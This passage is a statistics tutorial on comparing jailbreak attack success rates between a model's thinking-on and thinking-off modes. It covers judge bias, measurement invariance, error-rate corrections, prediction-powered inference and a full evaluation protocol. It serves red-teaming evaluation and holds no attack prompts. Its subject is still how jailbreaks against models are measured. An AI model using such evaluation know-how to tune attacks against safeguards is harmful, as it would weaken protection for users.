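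| Strict | The size of the errors | Shares of outputs above a threshold |

Personality tests given to language models fail even the configural level. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 standard questionnaires written for people. The models tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. In human answers, the questions fall into five groups that match five personality traits, but none of the three models showed this pattern. The models are old, but the example shows that a test can return normal-looking scores without measuring what it measures in people. A jailbreak rubric could fail similarly if it scored traces in one mode and answers in the other. For example, an item that checks for refusal phrases may track harm fairly well in final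 answers but hardly at all in traces that discuss whether a request is legal.

To see what metric and scalar invariance add, suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1, with an intercept of 0.1 and a loading of 0.8. If the average harm is 0.5 in both modes, the average score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. If thinking raises the intercept to 0.2, the average score with thinking on becomes 0.6, although the answers are no more harmful. If thinking instead lowers the loading to 0.6, the average falls to 0.4, and the judge underrates the most harmful answers by the most. In general,

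difference in average score = difference in intercepts + (loading × average harm, thinking on) − (loading × average harm, thinking off).

When the intercepts and loadings match, this reduces to the loading times the difference in harm. A comparison of averages therefore needs scalar invariance.

Psychologists disagree about which level of invariance a comparison requires. *An essay on measurement and factorial invariance* says that comparing means requires equal loadings, and suggests that stricter levels may matter less in basic research. But it requires strict invariance for most applications that aim at fairness. Wu, Li and Zumbo consider strict invariance necessary for any comparison between groups. Equal loadings are not enough for comparing inference modes, because a judge that adds 0.1 to the score of every answer produced with thinking on would pass that test.

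A threshold-based ASR needs more than scalar invariance. Suppose the correct score for every answer in both modes is 0.3, and scores above 0.5 count as successes. If the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2% of answers count as successes. If the standard deviation is 0.2, about 16% do. The average score is 0.3 in both cases, so a judge that is just noisier on long answers could make one mode look much more dangerous.

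Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found that an AI judge can nearly match people's average score and still differ substantially from them on the share of responses above a threshold. They compared 33 set-ups of AI judges with workers' ratings of AI-written work on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant acceptable. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored only 0.12 points higher than the workers on average, but it rated 17.3 percentage points more of the responses acceptable because its scores bunched near the threshold. Agreeing with workers about which response was better didn't ensure a similar share of acceptable ratings either. Twenty-five of the set-ups ordered pairs of responses with at least 60% accuracy, but across all 33, the share rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

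### Comparing nested models

To test the levels, a researcher first fits a model in which each mode has its own loadings, intercepts and error sizes. The researcher then constrains the loadings to be equal across modes, then the intercepts as well, and finally the error sizes. Each constraint can only worsen the fit or leave it unchanged. If a constraint makes the fit much worse, the modes probably differ in the parameters it set equal.

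The standard measure of the loss is the rise in chi-square, a statistic that grows as the fit gets worse. The researcher compares this rise with what chance would produce for the number of added constraints. That number is the difference in degrees of freedom between the models (Cheung, 2025, *Measurement Invariance*). With four judges and one harm factor, equal loadings add three constraints, equal intercepts add three more, and equal errors add four.

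Meredith compared the scores of 86 women and 71 men on 12 cognitive tests. Requiring the variation specific to each test to be the same for both sexes raised chi-square by 8.04 for two constraints (*p* = 0.018). Also requiring all differences in average scores to come from the abilities that the tests share raised it by another 47.8 for eight constraints, far more than chance would produce. Meredith attributes the remaining sex difference on the general knowledge test to the men in the sample having more education, and argues that biased items probably reflect factors like this, which the test wasn't meant to measure. In a comparison of inference modes, answer length could be such a factor.

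*Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators* notes that with a large sample, even a trivial mismatch makes the chi-square test significant, so researchers also look at indices of overall fit. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* accepts a stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015, but adds that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs. A jailbreak study should report how far the intercepts differ as well as whether the model passed, because readers can convert that difference into points of harm.

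Most of these tests assume separate groups, but an evaluator usually runs the same requests in both modes. The two answers to a request are more like one person's answers to a questionnaire taken twice, which Wu, Li and Zumbo also count as a comparison between groups. The statistical model then has to allow for correlation between the harm in the two answers, and between each judge's errors on them.

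### A regression for yes-or-no verdicts

Reise and colleagues also used item response theory, which models the chance of each possible response and so suits yes-or-no verdicts. A simple relative of these models is a regression for differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that one item or judge scores equal harm differently in two groups:

logit P(judged harmful) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × harm + *b*<sub>2</sub> × mode + *b*<sub>3</sub> × harm × mode.

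The logit is the logarithm of the odds. Harm comes from human ratings, and mode is 0 with thinking off and 1 with thinking on. If the judge is invariant, *b*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub> are both zero.

When *b*<sub>3</sub> is zero, *b*<sub>2</sub> shifts the judge's log-odds of flagging an answer by the same amount at every level of harm. Suppose *b*<sub>2</sub> is 0.6, and the judge has a 50% chance of flagging an answer with thinking off, which means log-odds of 0. With thinking on, an equally harmful answer has log-odds of 0.6, and its chance of being flagged is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.6</sup>), or about 65%. The shift in percentage points is smaller when the chance of flagging is already close to 0% or 100%.

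| Chance of a harmful verdict, thinking off | Chance at equal harm, thinking on |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 94% |

Suppose 20% of answers are truly harmful in both modes. If the judge has a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 90%, the expected attack success rate is 22% with thinking off and about 26% with thinking on.

The term *b*<sub>3</sub> measures whether the judge responds to harm more strongly in one mode. If turning thinking on lowers a judge's TPR from 90% to 80% and raises its FPR from 5% to 8%, *b*<sub>2</sub> is 0.5 and *b*<sub>3</sub> is −1.3. A regression without *b*<sub>3</sub> could average the underflagging of harmful answers with the overflagging of harmless ones and find almost no effect of mode, so a researcher should test the two terms together. It also helps to code harm so that zero is a meaningful rating, because *b*<sub>2</sub>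 is the effect of mode at a harm rating of zero, which no answer has on a scale from 1 to 5.

Errors in the human ratings can make an invariant judge appear to have DIF. Suppose 20% of answers are truly harmful with thinking off and 60% with thinking on. People label 90% of answers correctly, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% in both modes, with errors independent of the human errors. Among the answers that people call harmless, about 3% are really harmful with thinking off and 14% with thinking on. The judge rightly flags most of those, so it flags 12% of the answers labeled harmless with thinking off and 21% with thinking on. The regression would therefore show a clear effect of mode. Using several raters for each answer reduces the problem, as does a model that treats their ratings as imperfect measures of harm.

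### Rasch models of judges

With several judges and a rubric of several items, a many-facet Rasch model can estimate everything at once. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use one for language models that rate hate speech. Adapted to inference modes, it is

log-odds of a rating over the one below = harm of the output − difficulty of the item − severity of the judge − threshold for that rating − judge-by-mode term.

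A severe judge in this model needs more harm before it gives a high rating. For a single yes-or-no question, a *b*<sub>2</sub> of 0.6 corresponds to a judge-by-mode term of −0.6, because the judge becomes less severe with thinking on. The model assumes that all judges are equally sensitive to harm, so it has no equivalent of *b*<sub>3</sub> and fits a judge badly if that judge's sensitivity changes between modes.

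Sachdeva and Boudol used social media comments rated by more than 11,000 people. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each item's difficulty at values estimated from the human ratings, then placed nine language models on the same scale. All nine gave high ratings more readily than the median person. Reversing the order of the questions, which left the comments unchanged, made most of the models less ready to give high ratings, and the effect was significant for four of them. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of giving the next-higher rating fell by a factor of 1.84. The *b*<sub>2</sub> of 0.6 in the example above multiplies the odds by 1.82, so it is about as large a shift as GPT-OSS 120B showed when the question order changed.

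They then added terms for the group each comment targeted, which have the same form as judge-by-mode terms. Of these 126 terms, 82 were significant. The models could also agree closely even when the scale didn't work. On the item about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, yet the thresholds between ratings were out of order, so a higher rating didn't reliably require more hatefulness. A researcher comparing modes could first check the order of the thresholds in each mode.

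*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that allows sensitivity to vary. Judges scored the same material under an original prompt and under versions of it with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The model gave each version its own sensitivity and thresholds but kept the quality of the material the same across versions, so any difference comes from the prompt. Comparing modes is harder because the two answers are different texts, and only outside evidence such as human ratings can show whether they are equally harmful.

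In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of news summaries by humans and by 17 language models. The two panels' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but the correlation for how far ratings fell from the Rasch models' predictions was only 0.09. Using only expert raters and the larger language models raised the first correlation to 0.69 but left the second at 0.09. So a judge can rank outputs much as people do even when the outputs whose ratings the Rasch model predicts poorly are different for the judge and for people. If the gaps between ratings and predictions are larger in one mode, the judge's errors are probably larger there too, which violates strict invariance.

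These three studies cover hate speech, dialogue and news summaries rather than jailbreaks, and none compares inference modes. They show how to run the test, but not whether any jailbreak judge would pass it.

### A test on paired answers

Suppose a researcher runs 400 harmful requests with thinking on and off, keeps one final answer per request from each mode, and has four judges score all 800 answers. Three people who don't know the mode also rate the harm in each answer. Both modes need a reasonable number of harmful and harmless answers. If one mode produced 390 refusals and ten harmful answers, the researcher could estimate a judge's true positive rate in that mode only roughly.

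For each judge, the researcher fits a regression with harm alone, then adds mode, then harm × mode. If the later models fit clearly better, the judge isn't invariant. The 3,200 verdicts are not independent, because two answers to one request share a topic and several judges may make the same mistake on one answer. To account for this, the researcher can resample whole requests many times, keeping both answers and all their verdicts together, and refit the model each time. The spread of the estimates shows how uncertain *b*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub> are.

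The researcher then adds answer length to the model. The table shows made-up results for the four judges, all with *b*<sub>3</sub> near zero.

| Judge | *b*<sub>2</sub> without length | *b*<sub>2</sub> with length | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | Length accounts for most of the mode effect |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | Something else differs, such as warnings or formatting |
| C | 0.0 | −0.4 | Length bias and another effect cancel out |
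| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | No sign of bias between modes |

Judge A still measures the two modes differently. Answer length explains the bias, but judge A's ASR still includes all of it. Judge C compares the modes fairly on these answers, but it might not if the answers were longer or shorter.

This step works only if the lengths overlap. If every answer with thinking on is longer than every answer with thinking off, the regression can't separate mode from length except by extrapolating. Padding some answers and condensing others would help create overlap.

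For graded scores, the researcher can subtract the human rating from the judge's score and regress the difference on mode and length. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) demonstrates the length part in a tutorial on rating how appropriate language learners' requests are. The three AI raters' combined scores correlated at 0.88 with the human average and had almost the same mean. But the difference, AI score minus human score, rose by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of length (95% interval 0.15 to 0.32). Kishore simulated all the data and built in the length bias. The tutorial therefore shows that the regression can find a bias that agreement statistics miss, but it isn't evidence that real judges have one.

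Kishore also points out that subtracting one score from the other assumes both use the same units. A judge with no length bias might still spread its scores 25% wider than people do. Its scores would then exceed the human ratings by more on harmful answers, and if those answers are also longer, the regression would wrongly show a length bias. In Kishore's data, where length and human scores have a correlation of 0.38, the wider spread alone would produce a slope of about 0.1 points. Adding the human rating to the regression guards against this error.

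### When only some judges pass

Four judges, or four rubric items, will rarely all be invariant. Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén addressed this problem in a 1989 paper on partial invariance. Under partial invariance, the researcher lets the parameters that differ vary between modes and holds the rest equal. The invariant judges or items then link the two modes, so the researcher can still compare average harm.

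This lets us compare the model's harm estimates between modes, but not the raw scores. If one of four items scores 0.2 higher with thinking on at equal harm, the raw average of the four is still 0.05 too high, and any ASR calculated from it is also biased.

The researcher also has to know which items are sound. Cheung lists several methods for finding items that differ, including one that estimates how much the fit would improve if each constraint were dropped. These methods compare items with each other. Suppose three of four judges wrongly shift by 0.6 with thinking on, and the fourth correctly doesn't shift. Compared with the other three, the fourth looks biased by −0.6, and a researcher who trusted them would drop the constraints on the only sound judge. Human ratings can prevent this mistake.

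### A bias that every judge shares

All these tests are most clearly limited when every judge is wrong in the same way. Suppose three judges have different loadings, and the extra length of answers written with thinking on raises each judge's score by exactly as much as 0.2 more units of harm would.

| Judge | Loading | Score added by length | Score added by 0.2 units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
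| B | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A factor analysis of these scores cannot separate length from harm. It estimates that answers with thinking on are 0.2 units more harmful and finds equal loadings and intercepts, so the judges pass at the scalar level. If length instead added 0.1 to every judge's score, the pattern of increases would no longer match the loadings, and a large enough sample would reveal part of the problem.

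Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine models all rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted. They could detect this shared bias because they had fixed each comment's hatefulness using human ratings. If they had estimated it from the nine models alone, the comments would have looked more hateful, and they would have seen only the differences between the models. Shared bias can also make scores look more reliable. In Kishore's simulated data, the differences between responses that the analysis treats as real were larger in the AI scores than in the human ones, partly because the AI scores also reflected length.

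Adding a length term to the statistical model doesn't solve this without outside evidence about harm. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a model with such a term to GPT-4's verdicts on general questions. One standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to about 54%, which they call verbosity bias. They also found that GPT-4 favoured models from its own developer, which they describe as a violation of measurement invariance. But their analysis accounts for the average ability of each answering model, not for the quality of each answer. A model's longer answers may really be its better ones, and without human ratings the analysis can't separate that from a bias toward length.

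Even human ratings help only where people don't share the judges' bias.

### Small samples

A biased judge can also pass the test because the study is too small to detect the bias. Suppose a researcher has 100 equally harmful answers from each mode, and a judge flags half of them in both. The estimate of *b*<sub>2</sub> is zero, but if the answers are independent, its 95% interval runs from −0.55 to 0.55. If the judge has a 50% chance of flagging an answer with thinking off, its chance of flagging an equally harmful answer with thinking on could therefore be anywhere from 37% to 63%. If the true *b*<sub>2</sub> were 0.6, a study of this size would get a significant result only a little more than half the time.

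In a better test, the researcher first decides how much bias to tolerate. They might accept a *b*<sub>2</sub> between −0.2 and 0.2, which moves a 50% chance by at most five points, and call the judge invariant enough only if the whole confidence interval falls inside that range. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, an interval that narrow would require about 770 answers from each mode. Pairing the answers by request may reduce that number, but also testing *b*<sub>3</sub> or several length bands would increase it.

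## Correcting a comparison between modes

A judge that treats two modes differently can still support a comparison if the researcher knows its TPR and FPR in each mode. The expected ASR is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *a*, where *a* is the true success rate. Subtracting the FPR and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

true rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose systems A and B, with expected ASRs of 0.46 and 0.60, are one model with thinking off and on. The judge's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 with thinking off, and 0.90 and 0.30 with thinking on. The corrected rates are

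thinking off: (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50

thinking on: (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50.

The 14-point gap disappears. The formula can also return an impossible rate, such as a negative one when the ASR is below the FPR. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that this can happen when the error rates come from a group unlike the one under study. If the TPR equals the FPR, the denominator is zero and the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

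### What the correction costs

Dividing by TPR − FPR also magnifies random error. With 400 independent outputs per mode, the raw 14-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The correction divides by 0.6, so the corrected difference of zero has a margin of about 11 points, assuming the researcher knows the TPR and FPR exactly.

In practice, they come from a limited number of human labels. If people label *m*<sub>1</sub> harmful and *m*<sub>0</sub> harmless outputs in a mode, and the judge scores *n* others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

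[ASR(1 − ASR)/*n* + *a*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*<sub>0</sub>] / (TPR − FPR)².

With 100 harmful and 100 harmless labels per mode, the margin grows from 11 points to about 17. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term, so the margin would still be about 13 points even with unlimited outputs.

In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people. Similarly, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled negatives for one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero.

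When harm is rare, the FPR term usually dominates, so most of the labels should go to harmless outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an approximate rule for splitting them:

*m*<sub>0</sub> / *m*<sub>1</sub> = (1/ASR − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − TPR)).

For an ASR of 10%, an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 77%, this gives about four harmless labels for every harmful one.

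The choice of confidence interval also matters. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate. In their simulations with 200 labels, the adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time.

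### Using one mode's error rates for both

Labelling outputs from only one mode and applying its error rates to both can make the comparison less accurate than no correction, though it would halve the work. Applying the thinking-off error rates to the thinking-on ASR gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73. The corrected gap is then 23 points, compared with a raw gap of 14 points and a true gap of zero.

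*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real judges. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated difference, Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
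| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using the shared correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. The separate correction avoided that mistake, but its interval was too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR − FPR differs between the models before sharing error rates, but warns that finding no difference isn't enough to justify sharing them. The TPR and the FPR each have to match. In the example of thinking on and off, TPR − FPR is 0.60 in both modes, so they would pass this check, yet sharing the rates creates a 23-point error.

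### Scaling by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used a simpler correction, which multiplies each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. People only need to label the outputs the judge flagged. With thinking off, 380 of 460 flagged outputs are harmful, so the scaled rate is 0.46 × 0.826 = 0.38. With thinking on, 450 of 600 are harmful, so the scaled rate is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

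The two rates are still unequal, and both are below the true 0.50. Scaling removes the false alarms but doesn't restore the harmful outputs the judge missed. The result is always TPR × *a*, so a mode will look safer if the judge misses more of its harmful outputs. The ranking of attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could therefore change again if its judge missed more harm from some attacks than from others.

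The remedy is to label some of the unflagged outputs too:

true rate = ASR × (harmful share of flagged outputs) + (1 − ASR) × (harmful share of unflagged outputs).

With thinking off, 120 of the 540 unflagged outputs are harmful, which adds 0.12 to the 0.38. With thinking on, 50 of the 400 unflagged outputs are harmful, which adds 0.05 to the 0.45. Both rates are then 0.50.

Reading unflagged outputs matters most when the judge flags very little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which a judge flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects. Precision scaling would give an estimate of zero, and the Rogan–Gladen formula would give zero or less, so only reading the unflagged outputs could reveal the problem.

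### Combining judge scores with a labelled subsample

The correction requires some human labels, so Lee and colleagues compared it with simply reporting those labels. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time before the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited judged outputs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between chatbots, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

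Other methods start from the human labels and use the judge to sharpen them. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) has people label a random subsample, measures how far the judge's rate differs from theirs on it, and subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the rest. With thinking on, the judge's rate is 10 points too high on average, so PPI turns 0.60 into 0.50. A refinement called PPI++ uses

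human rate on the subsample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the subsample).

Setting λ to zero uses only the human labels, and setting it to one gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ uses the value of λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no verdicts under their assumptions. The table applies their formulas to the example. Each mode has 600 outputs. People label a random 200, and only the judge scores the other 400.

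| Method | Expected difference between modes | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 14 points | 7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 0 | 17 points |
| PPI | 0 | 11 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 10 points |
| PPI++ (λ about 0.4) | 0 | 9 points |

The judge narrows the margin by only about a point, because a judge that is right 80% of the time doesn't predict human labels very well. Lyu and Thompson, who studied workers' ratings of AI-written work, also found that combining judges' scores with human ratings made the estimates only slightly more precise at best, though calibrating the judges largely removed their average bias.

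PPI and PPI++ need the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the ones under study. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the labelled set has a different true success rate, while the Rogan–Gladen correction does not, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. This gives Rogan–Gladen an advantage when a researcher reuses old labels, but the error rates might not carry over to a mode that writes longer answers, because Lee and colleagues list response length among the things that may influence a judge. PPI++ is the better default for a researcher who labels a random sample from each mode.

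A regression can estimate the judge's bias and the difference between modes together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, treat each score as depending on who graded it and which model wrote the answer. For yes-or-no verdicts on two modes, their approach becomes

logit P(grader says harmful) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × mode + *b*<sub>2</sub> × judge + *b*<sub>3</sub> × judge × mode.

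Here "judge" is 1 for the automated judge and 0 for a person. In the example, people call half the outputs harmful in both modes, so *b*<sub>1</sub> is zero. The judge's rates of 0.46 and 0.60 make *b*<sub>3</sub>, the extra bias with thinking on, about 0.57. If a researcher leaves out *b*<sub>3</sub> and the judge scores far more outputs than people do, nearly all of that 0.57 is added to the estimate of *b*<sub>1</sub> and looks like a difference in safety.

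The framework can also include terms for individual graders, requests and answer length, and its Bayesian version gives a range of plausible values for each. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how biased real judges are.

### Why AlpacaEval's length control doesn't transfer

These corrections don't require knowing why a judge errs. Another approach is to remove the effect of length directly. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which tried to fix a benchmark that rewarded long answers. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers, and the score is the share the model wins. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition. Asking the baseline model to be concise lowered its score to 22.9%, and asking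 it for detail raised its score to 64.3%.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" fits a regression that predicts the log-odds of winning from the model that wrote the answer, the difficulty of the instruction, and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates each win rate to estimate what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. After this correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the correlation with the human rankings in Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

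This works for AlpacaEval because a model can give a good answer at many lengths. In a jailbreak evaluation, an output is often short because the model refused. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes, every short output is a refusal, and 60% of long outputs are harmful in both modes.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Short outputs | 80 | 50 |
| Long outputs | 20 | 50 |
| Harmful outputs | 12 | 30 |

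Thinking raises the true success rate from 12% to 30%. But outputs of the same length are equally likely to be harmful in both modes, so a length-controlled comparison shows no difference. The modes differ only in how often the model refuses, and controlling for length removes that difference.

Dubois and colleagues found a version of this problem. They cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the poor quality of the shortened answers to their length, so the model's score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on the size of the length term reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the original. Refusals create the same pattern even when nobody is trying to game the benchmark.

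The regression also needs each model to write both short and long answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this, and suggests prompting models for other lengths when they don't write both. In a jailbreak study, such a prompt could change whether the model complies, so it would create a new inference mode.

It is safer to let the judge's error rates vary with length than to adjust the success rate itself for length. Edwards and colleagues note that the TPR and FPR must vary with any variable that affects the judge's errors. Suppose a judge flags 2% of short refusals and 10% of harmless long outputs, and catches 90% of harmful ones. The measured ASR is then 2% on short outputs and 58% on long ones in both modes. Correcting each length band separately gives 0% and 60%. Weighting these rates by each mode's own mix of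 lengths gives 12% and 30% for the two modes, which preserves the real difference between them. This method requires separate labels for each band.

### Comparing answers that comply

Length control makes more sense when comparing only how harmful the compliant answers are. Even then, the model may comply with different requests in the two modes. Suppose that with thinking off, a model complies with 20 of 100 requests, with an average harm of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With thinking on, its answers to those 20 are equally harmful, and it also complies with 20 others, with an average harm of 0.4. The average among compliant answers falls from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the average over all 100 requests rises from 0.16 to 0.24. Comparing only requests that got a compliant answer in both modes removes this problem, but the result then covers only 20 of the 100 requests. It also depends on the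 judge recognising compliance equally well in both modes.

A researcher could instead match each compliant answer with one of similar length from the other mode. This assumes that the lengths overlap and that length itself isn't part of the harm. If thinking leads the model to give all eight paper-boat folds instead of three, matching on length discards the answers that show this difference. Small groups are another problem. Dubois and colleagues tested a related method, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers, and found it much easier to game than the regression. Cutting answers short raised the win rate by 40.8 points under this method, compared with 8.5 under the regression.

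Condensing is the most promising of these options but has the least evidence behind it. Another model would shorten every compliant answer to its usable instructions, and the judge would score the short versions. In the origami answer, for example, it would keep all eight folds and cut the history. This assumes that the condensing model keeps every harmful detail, adds none and works equally well on answers from both modes. A safety-trained model might refuse or quietly drop the dangerous step, so people would have to compare a sample of the condensed answers with the originals.

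### A full comparison, in order

A researcher who wants to know whether thinking makes a model easier to jailbreak could proceed as follows.

1. **Use the same prompts.** Both modes get the same requests and the same system prompt. The attack prompts need more thought. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, built against the system under test, from transfer attacks, built against another one. If someone optimised the prompts with thinking off, they are direct attacks in that mode and transfer attacks in the other. The researcher should either build them separately for each mode with equal effort or take them from a source that used neither.

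2. **Match the samples.** Each request gets the same number of outputs in both modes, with the same decoding settings. For a best-of-*K* rate, the TPR and FPR must describe verdicts on whole sets of *K* outputs, since error rates for single outputs don't apply to them. *Catching One in Five* ran into a similar mismatch and treats its corrected figures as only rough orders of magnitude.

3. **Let outputs end naturally.** The token limit should be high enough that nearly every output finishes. The researcher reports how many didn't in each mode, and calculates the rate with all of those counted as safe and again with all counted as harmful.

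4. **Save everything.** This includes the full text, the reason each output stopped, the settings, and the judge's version and verdicts.

5. **Score the trace and the final answer separately.** The answer score is the main comparison, because both modes have one. The researcher corrects any trace score with error rates measured on traces.

6. **Label judge positives and negatives from each mode.** For each mode, people label a random sample of the final answers that the judge flagged and another of those it didn't. They shouldn't see the mode or the judge's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, which its authors acknowledge may have pulled the labels towards it.

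7. **Correct each mode with its own labels.** The researcher multiplies the harmful share of each sample by the share of outputs it represents, then adds the two. With 600 outputs per mode and 100 labels from each group, the example's corrected difference would have a margin of about 9 points. A margin of 5 points would take about three times as many outputs and labels.

The weighting in the last step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 outputs, 40 of them correctly, and misses 19 harmful outputs among the other 950. Its TPR is 40 out of 59, or 68%. If people label all 50 flagged outputs and 50 of the unflagged ones, they will find about one missed output. Without weighting, those labels give a TPR of about 98% and an FPR of 17%, when the true FPR is about 1%. Because people labeled only one in 19 of the unflagged outputs, each of those labels has to count 19 times.

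Rechecking the cases where the human label and the judge disagree can catch mistakes in the labels. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled all 84 such cases without seeing the earlier label or the judge's verdict, and changed 18 labels. But rechecking only the disagreements can only make the judge look better, because a changed label always turns a disagreement into an agreement. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the label and the judge agreed.

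The researcher can compute the confidence interval by resampling whole requests, as in the invariance test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a similar method to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made the same point. It resampled the papers 10,000 times and drew new values for the judge's error rates each time, so the interval included uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the judge's error rates. A jailbreak study should publish the raw and corrected rates with the label counts for each mode. If the raw difference is statistically significant and the corrected one isn't, the study hasn't shown that the modes differ in safety.
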